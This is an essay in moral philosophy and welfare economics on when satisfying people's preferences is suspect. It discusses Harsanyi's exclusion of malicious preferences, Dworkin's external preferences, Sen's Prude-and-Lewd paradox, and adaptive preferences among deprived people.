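# Suspect desires: when satisfying people's preferences goes wrong

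## Why satisfy people's preferences, and what makes some of them suspect?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or state of affairs above another, such as tea above coffee or a country at peace above a country at war. Many economists and moral philosophers judge policies by how far they satisfy such rankings. If the people of a town would rather have a library than a car park, that looks like a good reason to build the library. But people also want to see their rivals ruined, to own gadgets that advertisers have persuaded them to want, and to take medicines that will do nothing for them. A preference is suspect when there is some reason not to satisfy it as it stands. Knowing why anyone thought preferences worth satisfying helps show what could count as such a reason.

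### Preferences, desires and satisfaction

Philosophers tend to write about desires and economists about preferences. To desire something is to want it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, connects the two by treating "Jack desires A" as short for "Jack prefers having A to not having it". Defining preferences in terms of desires is harder, because "Jack wants A more than B" is ambiguous. It can mean that Jack feels a stronger desire for A, that he would choose A if he had to pick, or that he actually pursues A. When no options are being compared, the two words are interchangeable.

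Harsanyi's Jack is a heavy smoker who has decided, after much thought, that the pleasure of smoking is not worth the risk to his health. He says he would much rather quit and has gone to a doctor for help, but he still lights up when the urge comes. His revealed preference, the one his choices display, is to smoke, while his stated preference is to quit. His informed preference is the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning, and nobody can observe it directly. Since Jack has weighed the risks, it is probably the same as his stated preference. But if he has an undiagnosed illness that will kill him within a month, his informed preference may well be to go on smoking, even though he tells the doctor he wants to quit.

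The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, though most economists did not follow him. Jack's case is one reason to be cautious about this definition. Another is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

"Satisfaction" is also a technical word here. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whether or not the person knows it or feels pleased. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) illustrates this with a case from Derek Parfit. You meet a stranger who has what everyone believes to be a fatal disease, you strongly want the stranger to recover, and you never meet again. Years later the stranger recovers, and your desire is satisfied even though you never hear of it.

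### Three reasons to give people what they want

The most ambitious reason to satisfy people's preferences comes from the desire theory of welfare, which says that a person's life going well consists in their getting what they want. Its supporters start from the idea that what is good for a person must appeal to that person in some way. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we could benefit a woman by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. The theory also fits the fact that people want more than pleasant states of mind. Harsanyi argues that we want love and respect, not merely the belief that we have them. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mostly want the children to be happy, and their own pleasure is secondary.

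Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, uses the name "preference autonomy" for the principle that in deciding what is good or bad for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He accepted that people do not always want what is good for them. But he thought that "this is bad for him, though he wants it" makes sense only as a claim that the man's present want conflicts with his own preferences at some deeper level, the ones he would have if he were well informed, careful and calm.

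Economists had reasons of their own for liking this approach. Their predecessors had explained choices by the pursuit of pleasure, and around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way of measuring pleasure. Harsanyi lists two attractions of switching to preferences. Economists could drop an outdated psychology on which everyone is always after pleasure, and they could work from choices, which are public, where happiness is open only to introspection. (He adds that choices do not always show what people really prefer. Jack's don't.)

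Preferences also turned out to yield numbers. The trick, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to look at the risks a person will take. Harsanyi imagines a Mr X who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. If Mr X weighs outcomes by their probabilities, then winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing $5, perhaps because he needs the deposit on a car. Write U₁ for the number that represents how well an outcome satisfies the first person's preferences, U₂ for the second person's, and so on up to the nth. If these numbers are comparable across people, as Harsanyi argues they are, the moral value of the outcome is their average:

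W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Under the formula, anything a person prefers can contribute to that person's U, and through it to W. Unless someone filters the preferences first, satisfying a wish to see a neighbour humiliated raises W, just as satisfying a wish for a decent meal does.

A more modest reason for satisfying people's preferences is that they are evidence of what is good for them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson deny that welfare is preference satisfaction. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), they point out that people's preferences are not always about their own interests, and that even people who are looking after themselves can prefer what is worse for them because they believe something false. Preferences may still be a reliable sign of what is good for people if those people are concerned with their own interests and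 are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, takes from Hausman's later statement of the view three conditions under which a person's preferences are evidence of what is good for her. She must have true beliefs about the options, be competent to judge which of them is good for her, and be choosing with her own good in view. Someone who meets all three conditions will refuse a drink laced with arsenic. Someone who fails one might drink it because she does not know what arsenic is, or because she is in such a state that death looks good to her. She might also drink it knowingly, because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions contains the same poison. Her choice is not evidence that the drink is good for her in any of these cases, though in the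 last she has made no mistake.

To know whether the conditions hold, an economist already needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman answers that platitudes are enough, since we can know that enjoyment makes lives better and illness makes them worse without settling the philosophy of welfare. Hersch replies that these platitudes can equally support other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys, so when the measures disagree, the evidential view gives no special reason to go by preferences. This seems right as an objection to relying on preferences alone, but it does not undermine the more limited point that a preference loses its force as evidence when one of the conditions fails.

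People also have a claim to run their own lives, which is a reason to satisfy their preferences whether or not doing so makes anyone better off. In his last and very painful illness, Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers, saying that he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Harsanyi uses such cases to argue that only a patient's own considered judgement can settle what is in his interest. But suppose Freud was wrong about his interest, and the drug would have made his last weeks better by any standard, including his own. It still seems that nobody had the right to give it to him secretly.

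This reason is easy to confuse with the value people place on freedom. Harsanyi objected that a strict utilitarian could never read a novel for fun while there were poor people to look after, so he gave free choice a value of its own, V. If one course of action would produce utility W* and another a lower utility W**, a person may still take the second so long as W** + V is at least as great as W*. Freedom is then one more thing that people want, and a big enough gain elsewhere outweighs it. Those who speak of a claim usually mean something firmer, that making Freud more comfortable could not by itself justify drugging him. The claim is also narrower, since it covers Freud's preferences about his own treatment but not about his neighbour's.

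Hersch observes that someone might think a democratic government ought to satisfy people's preferences because it ought to enact their will, whether or not doing so is good for them.

The three reasons have different implications when Jack asks a friend to buy him cigarettes. If preferences are evidence of welfare, this one is poor evidence, since Jack thinks smoking is bad for him. If Jack has a claim to run his own life, the friend should not hide Jack's lighter, but it is far from obvious that the friend has to buy the cigarettes. On the desire theory, the answer depends on whether the preference that counts is the one Jack has now or the one he formed after thinking it over.

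### Aim, source and belief

Doubts about a preference mostly concern what it aims at, where it came from, or what beliefs it rests on. Sorting cases this way keeps different objections separate, though it does not settle any of the cases.

Some people would enjoy torturing kittens, and their desire to do so is suspect because of what it is a desire for. Heathwood finds it hard to see why full and vivid information about what the torture involves must always extinguish such a desire, though one might hope it would. The torturer may know exactly what he is doing, and may have developed the taste without anyone's influence.

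A preference can also be suspect because of where it came from. Heathwood mentions a person whom subliminal advertising has brainwashed into wanting some silly gadget. Even if the gadget harms nobody and works just as the buyer expects, the way the person came to want it bothers us. A similar worry arises about people who cannot get what they want and adjust their preferences until they want only what they have.

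A preference may be suspect because it rests on a false belief. Harsanyi describes Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron prefers medicine B because he thinks it is the best, when in fact it is quite ineffective against his type of pneumonia. There is nothing wrong with wanting to get well, and his mistake may be an honest one.

A single preference can be suspect for two of these reasons. Suppose a shopkeeper wrongly believes that the woman across the street reported him to the tax office, and he now wants her business to fail. His preference rests on a false belief and aims at another person's loss. If he learned the truth, he would probably drop the grudge, which suggests that it depended on the false belief. But wanting her ruined would still be suspect if she really had reported him, so the false belief is not the only thing wrong with his preference.

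### What benefits a person and what ought to be satisfied

The claim that satisfying a preference would not benefit the person who has it neither implies nor follows from the claim that the preference ought not to be satisfied. The two claims are easy to confuse when a preference looks bad.

If you want a stranger to recover from a fatal disease and he does, but you never hear of it, most people find it implausible that his recovery makes your life go better. It would still be mad to conclude that your desire ought to go unsatisfied. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett (2025) uses cases like this to argue that the desire theory of well-being should count a person's desire only when they want something for their own sake. A father can want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his, and on Barrett's proposal her winning is good for him only in the second case. The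 desires this excludes aren't necessarily bad, since many of our best desires are for other people's sake.

Conversely, there can be preferences that nobody should satisfy even though doing so would benefit the person who has them. Harsanyi's theory commits him to this. He says that sadism, envy, resentment and malice may be among a person's "true" preferences, and so survive any amount of information and careful thought. By the principle of preference autonomy, satisfying them would then be good for the person. But Harsanyi excludes them when working out what society should bring about because, he argues, goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

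Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that some theorists would exclude immoral preferences when working out what is good for a person, while others object that being good for someone is different from being morally good. The objectors have the stronger case about welfare, since a spiteful man who gets his way may be better off. But their objection doesn't settle whether anyone should help him.

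A bad aim mainly affects whether a preference ought to be satisfied, not whether satisfying it is good for the person. The exceptions are aims that are pointless and harm nobody. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose one ambition is to count the blades of grass in parks and on well-trimmed lawns. People doubt that the counting is good for him, but hardly anyone would want to stop him.

A false belief behind a desire matters first because it affects whether satisfying the desire would benefit the person. Medicine B will not cure Ron, so if curing him was the only reason to give it to him, there is no reason to. But the fact that B does not work doesn't settle whether a doctor may refuse him B after explaining the facts, or give him A against his will. Those are questions about paternalism, which means overriding or steering someone's choice for that person's own good.

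Of the three, the source of a preference is the hardest to classify. It might bear on benefit, if a person gains nothing from getting a gadget that someone else made them want. It might bear on what ought to be satisfied, even if the buyer is delighted, because every sale pays the advertiser who created the wish. Or it might bear on neither, since a child has about as little say in coming to like their mother's cooking as the buyer had in the advertisement, and that fondness doesn't seem suspect.

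## Should preferences to harm or control other people count?

Adding up everyone's preferences can favor cruelty when enough people want to see someone hurt. Suppose a mayor can order a man to crawl across the market square in front of sixty people. The man would lose 100 units of preference satisfaction, and each onlooker, who mildly wants to see this, would gain 2. The onlookers gain 120 in total, so the order produces a net gain of 20. On Harsanyi's formula, which averages over all 61 people, W goes up by 20/61, or about 0.33. In general, if the victim loses L and each onlooker gains g, the cruelty increases total satisfaction once there are more than L/g onlookers (here, 50), even if each onlooker's preference is weak.

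Critics of utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total or average welfare, have made the same point with less artificial cases. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses two. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence a prejudiced majority finds disagreeable, and warned that a utilitarian calculation might well favour removing them. The economist Amartya Sen imagined two societies in which a poor man gains at a rich man's expense. In one, the government gives some of the rich man's wealth to the poor man. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. If the gains and losses in welfare are the same size in both societies, anyone who considers only those amounts has to rank the two equally.

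### Do cruel preferences lose in practice?

Some utilitarians accept that a desire to harm others could in principle outweigh the suffering it causes, but deny that this is a serious objection to their theory. J.J.C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. He thought we recoil from sadists because in practice they invariably do harm, which utilitarians already count. R.M. Hare conceded that we ought to satisfy a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering this caused, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi's desire was that intense. Hare held that people learn their moral principles for use in ordinary life, so a theory's conflict with those principles in fantastic cases is not a strong objection to it.

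This has some merit. The market square calculation, for example, left out fear. If each onlooker worries about being the next to crawl, and the worry reduces each one's gain by 1, the crowd's total gain falls to 60, which is less than the man's loss of 100. But the onlookers will worry only if they think it could happen to them. If the mayor always picks on a small group that none of them belongs to, as in Williams's case, they can enjoy themselves without fear.

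Harsanyi, though a utilitarian, pointed out that with enough Nazis per victim, the Nazis' total satisfaction would outweigh the victims' suffering, however mild each Nazi's satisfaction and however terrible each victim's suffering. Hare thought this ratio would also have to be unrealistically high. Chang is less sure, given the violence of actual ethnic hatreds, and adds that most decisions are not about genocide. If the other arguments for and against an immigration restriction are evenly balanced, counting the satisfaction of xenophobes could decide the matter.

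Spite also exists outside philosophers' examples. People sometimes punish others who have just cooperated with them. Baumann and Baumann (2025) argue in *When Reciprocity Is Not Enough* that spiteful preferences can explain this behaviour in cases where reciprocity cannot.

Hare also argued, as do the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, that if institutions refuse to indulge cruel desires, people may drop them, and everyone will be better off in the long run. That may well be true of many prejudices. But as Chang says, we would still oppose persecution if we became convinced that the prejudice behind it would never fade. The practical reply usually leads to the right verdict, but it makes the wrongness of persecuting ten people depend on how many others would enjoy it and whether they might outgrow the desire.

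### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi preferred to change the sum by leaving out antisocial preferences, which are preferences for another person's harm or loss. In the passage that Chang quotes, he argues that all our moral commitments to other people are based on goodwill and sympathy, so goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. A sadist remains a member of the moral community, which excludes only the part of his personality that harbours the hostile feelings. In the market square, the onlookers' 2 units each drop out of the sum, leaving only the loss of 100. Their preferences for decent meals and shorter working days still count.

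Harsanyi presented this as a consequence of utilitarian ethics. That is doubtful, because he had two derivations of utilitarianism and neither yields the exclusion.

One derivation asks which of two societies you would rather live in if you had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Harsanyi says that to answer, you have to imagine being in each person's position, with that person's own tastes, upbringing and psychology. In the square, you would have a 1 in 61 chance of being the man who crawls and a 60 in 61 chance of being someone who enjoys it. Your expected gain is (60 × 2 − 100)/61, the same 0.33 as before, so if you choose by expected gain, you choose the society with the crawling.

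The other derivation starts from axioms. One of them, a version of the Pareto principle, holds that if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. Suppose an envious man wants his neighbour to lose an honorary title, and nobody else, including the neighbour, cares either way. The axiom then implies that taking the title away is an improvement. But if envy doesn't count, there is no reason to take it away. Harsanyi can keep both the axiom and the exclusion only by applying the axiom to preferences he has already censored, and the axiom gives no grounds for censoring them.

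Harsanyi's remaining argument appeals to goodwill. If a spiteful man is better off for getting his way, goodwill towards him gives some reason to let him have it, and goodwill towards his victim gives a reason to stop him. Someone who simply weighs these reasons is still counting the spiteful preference along with the others. To exclude it, Harsanyi needs the further claim that goodwill towards a person does not extend to his hostile wishes. This is plausible, since a mother can want the best for her son without wanting him to win his feuds. But the claim is a judgement about which wishes deserve sympathy, and it does not follow from adding up satisfactions.

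Welfarists hold that how good a state of the world is depends entirely on how individuals are faring in it. Bramble's *Welfarism* distinguishes pure welfarists, who look only at how well off people are, from impure welfarists, who may also look at what kind of well-being it is. Impure welfarists can say that a malicious pleasure is good for the person who feels it but doesn't make the world better, and Harsanyi's exclusion fits this view. Pure welfarists have to explain our revulsion in some other way. Irwin Goldstein separates the pleasure, which is good for the malicious person, from the person's character, which is bad. Fred Feldman suggests that pleasure in ugly or bestial things may be worth less even to the person who has it. But if the onlookers gained 1 each instead of 2, their pleasure would still outweigh the harm once the crowd reached 101 instead of 51. Discounting hostile preferences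 instead of excluding them has the same problem.

So the exclusion is an addition to utilitarianism, at least in the forms Harsanyi derived. Chang acknowledges that a theory that considers the source of satisfaction as well as its amount is no longer utilitarian in Sen's sense. This is a problem for someone who wanted everything to follow from adding up satisfaction impartially, but for anyone else the exclusion is much easier to accept than the mayor's order.

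### Votes about other people's lives

Harsanyi excludes only preferences based on ill will, but people can want to control others without wishing them ill. Someone who wants to ban a religion may be sincerely worried about the believers' souls. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin therefore distinguished personal preferences from external ones. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's entry *Preference* describes a personal preference as one about what I do or get, and an external preference as one about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that the only defensible utilitarianism would count personal preferences and ignore external ones.

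Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty-five people want the pool for their own use, and forty want the theatre for theirs. Another ten would use neither but back the theatre because they despise swimmers. The theatre wins by 50 to 45 if the town counts every preference, but the pool wins by 45 to 40 if it counts only personal ones.

Dworkin objects that the swimmers lost because of what other people think of them. He thought utilitarianism appeals to us because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. Once external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on how much respect or affection others have for him and his way of life. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

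H.L.A. Hart, another legal philosopher, attacked the charge of double counting in a 1979 essay that appears in Nino's *Rights* (1992). Dworkin's own example had been a pool that non-swimmers support for the sake of the swimmers. Hart argued that the town counts nobody's preference twice in such a case, because the swimmer and his disinterested neighbour have one preference each and each counts once. Ignoring the neighbour's would be undercounting, which is presumably just as bad. In the vote about the theatre, fifty people back it and the town counts fifty preferences. Real double counting would mean giving each of the forty theatre-goers two ballots, so that they beat the swimmers by 80 to 45 without the theatre's ten other supporters. Limiting everyone to one ballot would fix that, but it would not exclude the ten.

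Hart seems to be right about this. If we replace the ten who despise swimmers with ten who never go to plays but would be pleased for their neighbours to have a theatre, the totals stay the same, and the theatre-goers get extra support in the same sense. Yet hardly anyone would say that these ten had wronged the swimmers. So if something is wrong with counting the original ten, it must be the content of their preference, as Hart says, and not the mere fact that it concerns other people.

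Dworkin later said he had meant "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it. The argument is clearer in the case of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of what they prefer, and Jews less, just because of who they are. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences have equal weight, so they must regard the Nazi's theory as false. Dworkin thought they could not consistently put it into effect while trying to defeat it.

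Chang doubts that this would be inconsistent. A utilitarian can argue against a rival theory and still count its supporters' preferences, as Kaplow and Shavell do with people's tastes for fairness. The position would still be odd, because the utilitarian would make some people worse off in their own lives to satisfy political beliefs he considers mistaken. Dworkin's argument would also exclude the political preferences of people who follow John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice, since they, like the Nazi, aren't utilitarians.

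Excluding external preferences is also difficult in practice, because ballots don't record voters' motives. Dworkin's example is a white applicant who supports a law school that excludes black students. He may despise them, which makes his preference external, or he may only want less competition for a place, which makes it personal. Dworkin's solution was to give people rights to liberties that external preferences would probably defeat in a vote, such as free speech and free choice in sexual relations.

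Hart objected that this argument makes rights depend on which prejudices people happen to hold, so that members of a society have fewer rights as it becomes more tolerant. The argument also gives no protection against a tyrant who never claimed to serve the general welfare. Hart added that personal preferences can threaten liberties too, as when people want to silence a speaker because they fear for their own prosperity. He thought we should say directly that freedom of worship matters too much in a human life to depend on how many people are for or against it. That may be the better defence of worship, but it does not help the swimmers, since using a municipal pool is hardly a basic liberty. They have to argue that contempt for them was no reason to build a theatre, which is close to what Harsanyi said about malice.

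### Kind preferences are external too

If the town ignores every external preference, it ignores the benevolent ones as well as the contemptuous ones. Hart's example is the 1967 reform of England's law against homosexual acts. He thought heterosexual liberals, who wanted nothing for themselves, may well have tipped the balance in favour of reform, yet Dworkin's rule would have excluded their wishes.

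There is a case for leaving out even kind preferences about other people. Suppose a hospital has one bed and two children need it. An orphan would gain 15 units from treatment. The other child would gain 10, but has eight loving relatives who would each gain 1 if that child were treated. Counting the relatives' gains gives the bed to the child who needs it less, by 18 to 15, because the orphan has nobody to care about her.

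Benevolence causes this problem only when it is partial. If each of n people cared about every other person's satisfaction to the same degree, k, counting this goodwill would multiply the total by 1 + (n − 1)k. The multiplier is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies would not change. Chang therefore argues for excluding sympathies that favour some people over others, on the ground that someone equally concerned for everyone would not let nepotism or tribal feeling decide public policy.

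Harsanyi himself at first counted people's extra concern for family and friends among their personal preferences, but later came to think that social utility should exclude all external preferences. His original argument does not support this change. Perhaps goodwill toward other people cannot oblige us to help satisfy their malicious desires, but it might still oblige us to help satisfy their kind ones. An impartial person also has no obvious reason to ignore a father's grief at his child's death, since that grief is part of his own life.

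Dworkin went further and excluded personal preferences that depend on external ones. For example, an ascetic may consume little so that others can have more, and an environmentalist may give up evenings to recycle on principle. Chang points out that if these preferences don't count, a planner has some reason to make the ascetic consume more and the environmentalist recycle less. Kaplow and Shavell give a similar example of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the money alone but does so because it pleases the audience. If the pleasure she takes in pleasing them doesn't count, she ought not to perform.

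Chang's amendment counts people's moral views when they shape how those people want to live, but not when the aim is to impose the views on others. This resolves the cases of the ascetic and the recycler. It still requires a line between a person's own life and other people's, and critics have doubted whether anyone can draw it clearly.

### The prude, the lewd and the book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that meddlesome preferences create a problem even when everybody agrees. He started from the idea that some matters are a person's own business. Sen says society should let you choose whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most people are nosey enough to feel that you must do one or the other.

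His famous example has two people, whom writers on the paradox call Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three possible outcomes:

- N: nobody reads the book.
- P: only Prude reads it.
- L: only Lewd reads it.

Prude would like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would sooner read it himself, because he thinks there is less danger in that, as a retelling that Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes explains. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude's shock even more. Writing > for "is better than", their rankings are:

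- Prude: N > P > L
- Lewd: P > L > N

Suppose we accept two principles. Under the principle of liberty, each person decides whether he himself reads the book. Under the weak Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

| Comparison | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L and N | They differ only in whether Lewd reads, and he wants to | L > N |
| N and P | They differ only in whether Prude reads, and he doesn't want to | N > P |
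| P and L | Both men prefer P | P > L |

Together, these give P > L > N > P, so whichever outcome we pick, another is better. No ranking of the three outcomes satisfies both principles, even though both look undemanding.

Excluding external preferences breaks the circle. If Prude cared only about not reading the book and Lewd only about reading it, both would prefer L to P, and L would be the best outcome by either principle. But the actual Prude and the actual Lewd both prefer P, so a society that chooses L on the basis of their personal preferences gives each of them something he likes less. Kaplow and Shavell claim that this problem is general, and that any standard that depends on anything besides how well off each person is will sometimes recommend a policy that makes everyone worse off.

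Sen concluded that the Pareto principle must sometimes give way. The philosopher Allan Gibbard concluded instead that people should be able to waive their rights. Lewd can promise not to read the book if Prude promises to read it. If both agree, the outcome is P, where only Prude reads it. On this view, a liberal would be wrong to stop them.

Sen replied that Lewd may have no way of checking that Prude has read the book, and that a convinced liberal might refuse the bargain because he thinks that what Prude reads is none of his business. He also objected that under Gibbard's rule, personal rights always lose when they conflict with the Pareto principle. Chang answers that the difficulty of enforcing the bargain doesn't show that it would be bad if it could be kept. If one of the two refuses on principle, then they don't both prefer P, and the conflict disappears. And a right loses only when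 its holder would rather give it up.

These answers work reasonably well for two willing bargainers, but they may not settle the wider problem. Zamora Bonilla describes a 2019 proof by Chung that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle under more sophisticated assumptions. The answers also suggest that there is less reason to exclude a meddlesome preference when the person it targets consents. Prude can sell his right to leave the book unread, and Lewd's motive for buying that right is his own business. The man in the market square has not consented to anything, and the sixty onlookers are not offering him anything in return.

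### Harmful or merely disliked

Social disapproval is a poor test of which preferences to leave out, because majorities have condemned many harmless things. Dworkin's examples of what people have wanted to prohibit on moral grounds include contraception and homosexuality. Several American states used to forbid people of different races to marry. A planner in one of those states who excluded every preference that most people disapproved of would have excluded an interracial couple's wish to marry and kept their neighbours' wish to prevent it.

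A better test is what it would take to satisfy the preference. The onlookers in the square get what they want only if the man suffers. A job applicant may leave a rival worse off, but he loses nothing he wanted if the rival finds a better job elsewhere. The couple can have what they want if the neighbours leave them alone.

The neighbours' own preference is harder to classify. They may bear the couple no ill will and may even think they are saving them from sin. But they can get what they want only if the couple live differently, which would be a great loss to the couple. Harsanyi's exclusion might not cover the neighbours' preference, since they feel no malice. Dworkin's would, but it would also cover the preference of the liberals who wanted reform in 1967, even though they wanted to give other people back a choice rather than take one away, as the neighbours do.

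John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends a principle that fits this difference, that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. The neighbours might reply that the marriage harms them because knowing about it upsets them, and their distress may be real, as it was for Williams's prejudiced majority. But if distress at how other people live counted as harm, an otherwise harmless practice would become more harmful the more people hated it, and Mill's principle would give the least protection to the people who most need it. Harm therefore has to mean more than such distress, such as injury or the loss of a liberty.

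Some complaints about other people's conduct are still legitimate. Chang would count a wish not to come across pornography as a reason to restrict its public display, because the wish concerns what people want in their own lives. That reasoning does not cover a wish that nobody look at it at home. A wish for someone's loss is not always suspect either. A woman may want the man who burgled her house to go to prison. We can justify imprisoning him by counting her preference, and other people's, not to be burgled, without giving weight to any pleasure she might take in his misery.

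In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the United States Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced white mother custody of her child because she had married a black man. The justices accepted that private biases, such as neighbours' prejudice, might be beyond the reach of the law, but ruled that the law could not give effect to them.

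## When does the origin of a preference count against it?

A boy who grows up in Naples will probably like strong coffee and support the local football club without having chosen either taste. If he had grown up in Osaka, he would want other things, but nobody thinks this is a reason to stop him from going to a match. Every preference has causes that the person did not choose, so if such causes were enough to make a preference suspect, all preferences would be.

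Yet some origins do seem to matter. Suppose a man's captors train him to love captivity. His contentment is hardly a reason to leave him there. His preference harms nobody else, so Harsanyi's rule against counting malicious preferences doesn't exclude it, and he may be right about every fact of his situation. If something is wrong with the preference, it must be how he came to have it. But it is hard to say how his case differs from that of the boy in Naples.

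### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked how a utilitarian should judge a policy of keeping grapes from foxes. If harm means frustrating someone's preferences, the policy does the fox no harm, because he doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, and it would be circular to justify the policy by a preference that it produced.

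The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit his limited options. Elster did not think all such fitting was bad. He contrasted the fox's change with "character planning", in which people deliberately shape their own desires. A Stoic who trains himself to care less about wealth also ends up wanting what he can have, but he knows what he is doing and has a reason for it. The fox's preference changes without his awareness, because it is uncomfortable to want something out of reach. Elster also thought that changes like the fox's tend to make people think less of what they can't get, whereas character planning tends to make them think more of what they have.

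Elster also suggested ways to tell adaptation from learning. A farm hand who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what cities are like, in which case the preference should last. If he would prefer the farm again as soon as he had to live there, he was only adapting to wherever he lived. Elster argued that if someone is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped their wish to do it.

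Knowing whether a preference came from unconscious adaptation or deliberate planning is less helpful in deciding whether to satisfy it. A man serving a life sentence may stop missing the sea without noticing, which seems a mercy. Another prisoner, whose sentence is unjust, may set out to enjoy his cell and succeed, but his jailers could not cite his success as a reason to keep him there. Only the second man planned his contentment, but neither man's contentment shows that prison does people no harm.

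### Contentment among the deprived

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen doesn't believe that this person's contentment means he is doing well. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he explains why such contentment may be common. People who have always lived with inequality may not know that things could change, or may have given up hope that they will. It makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible, because this saves them from constant disappointment.

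The desire theory of welfare has a problem when people stop wanting things they lack. Suppose a woman wants ten things, including enough to eat, a doctor when she is ill and schooling for her daughters, and has three of the ten. She then stops wanting six of the seven things she lacks. She used to have 30 per cent of what she wanted, and now she has 75 per cent, or three things out of four. If we instead subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, her score rises from −4 to +2, though nothing else in her life has changed. Counting only satisfied desires would keep her score at 3 throughout. But on any of these measures, building a clinic would not raise her score if she has stopped wanting one.

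The best-known evidence comes from a 1944 survey of the area around Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the great Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Sen compared the answers of widows and widowers in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, against 2.5 per cent of the widows. For "indifferent" health alone, which depends more on how people see themselves, the figures were 45.6 per cent of the widowers and none of the widows.

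The widows are unlikely to have been so much healthier. Women tend to outlive men when they get similar food and care, yet Sen calculates that India in the 1980s would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's average. But the survey recorded what people said about their health, not what they wanted. The widows may have stopped noticing their ailments or thought them not worth mentioning to an official. Either way, they could still have badly wanted to feel stronger. The figures are therefore better evidence that deprived people under-report their troubles than that they stop wanting to be rid of them.

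Sen distinguishes wanting a thing from valuing it. He thinks someone can learn to be happy without something and still value it. If he is right, asking people what they value may reveal a loss that asking them what they want would miss.

Modest desires that result partly from deprivation can also make it worse. In Sen's account, the members of a household all gain by living together but have conflicting interests in how the gains are divided. A woman who attaches little value to her own well-being tends to get less. If she goes without education or paid work as a result, she will also be in a weaker position the next time the family divides things up.

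In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh who were severely undernourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this, since they knew no other way to live. Afterwards they began asking local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. If we go only by how many of their desires were satisfied, the programme at first made them worse off.

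For Nussbaum, whether an adjusted preference is suspect depends on what the person has adjusted to going without. She lists central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as living a life of normal length, enjoying good health and being safe from assault. A preference is suspect if it comes from giving up on one of these. She doesn't object to adjustment in general, since children who wish they could fly like birds get over it and are probably better for it.

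Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) also relies on a conception of a good life, but adds a question about what would happen if things improved. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and if she would probably change it after examining it and living in better conditions. The women in Andhra Pradesh fit this description well. Khader also warns against assuming that people who put up with deprivation cannot judge their own interests. A woman who always eats last, for instance, may want food as much as anyone, and may have decided that a quarrel with her husband's family would cost her more. (Whether it matters that an unjust custom set those terms is a further question.)

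### When adapting makes sense

Most people constantly adapt their preferences to their circumstances and would be worse off if they didn't. A runner who ruins her knee takes up swimming, and after a few years she prefers it. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many preferences of this kind are rational and worth pursuing. He would distinguish them from sour grapes by whether the person still endorses the preference after thinking about how she came to have it. The swimmer can do that without pretending that running was never fun.

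The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing what disabled people say about their lives as mere adaptation. Many say they value being disabled and would not want to be otherwise. A critic may answer that they have only adapted to a bad situation. But people in a good situation that they could not leave would say much the same. To tell the two apart, the critic has to assume that disability is bad for people, which is the question the testimony was supposed to help answer. A critic could use the same reasoning to dismiss a man who says he is happy to be gay.

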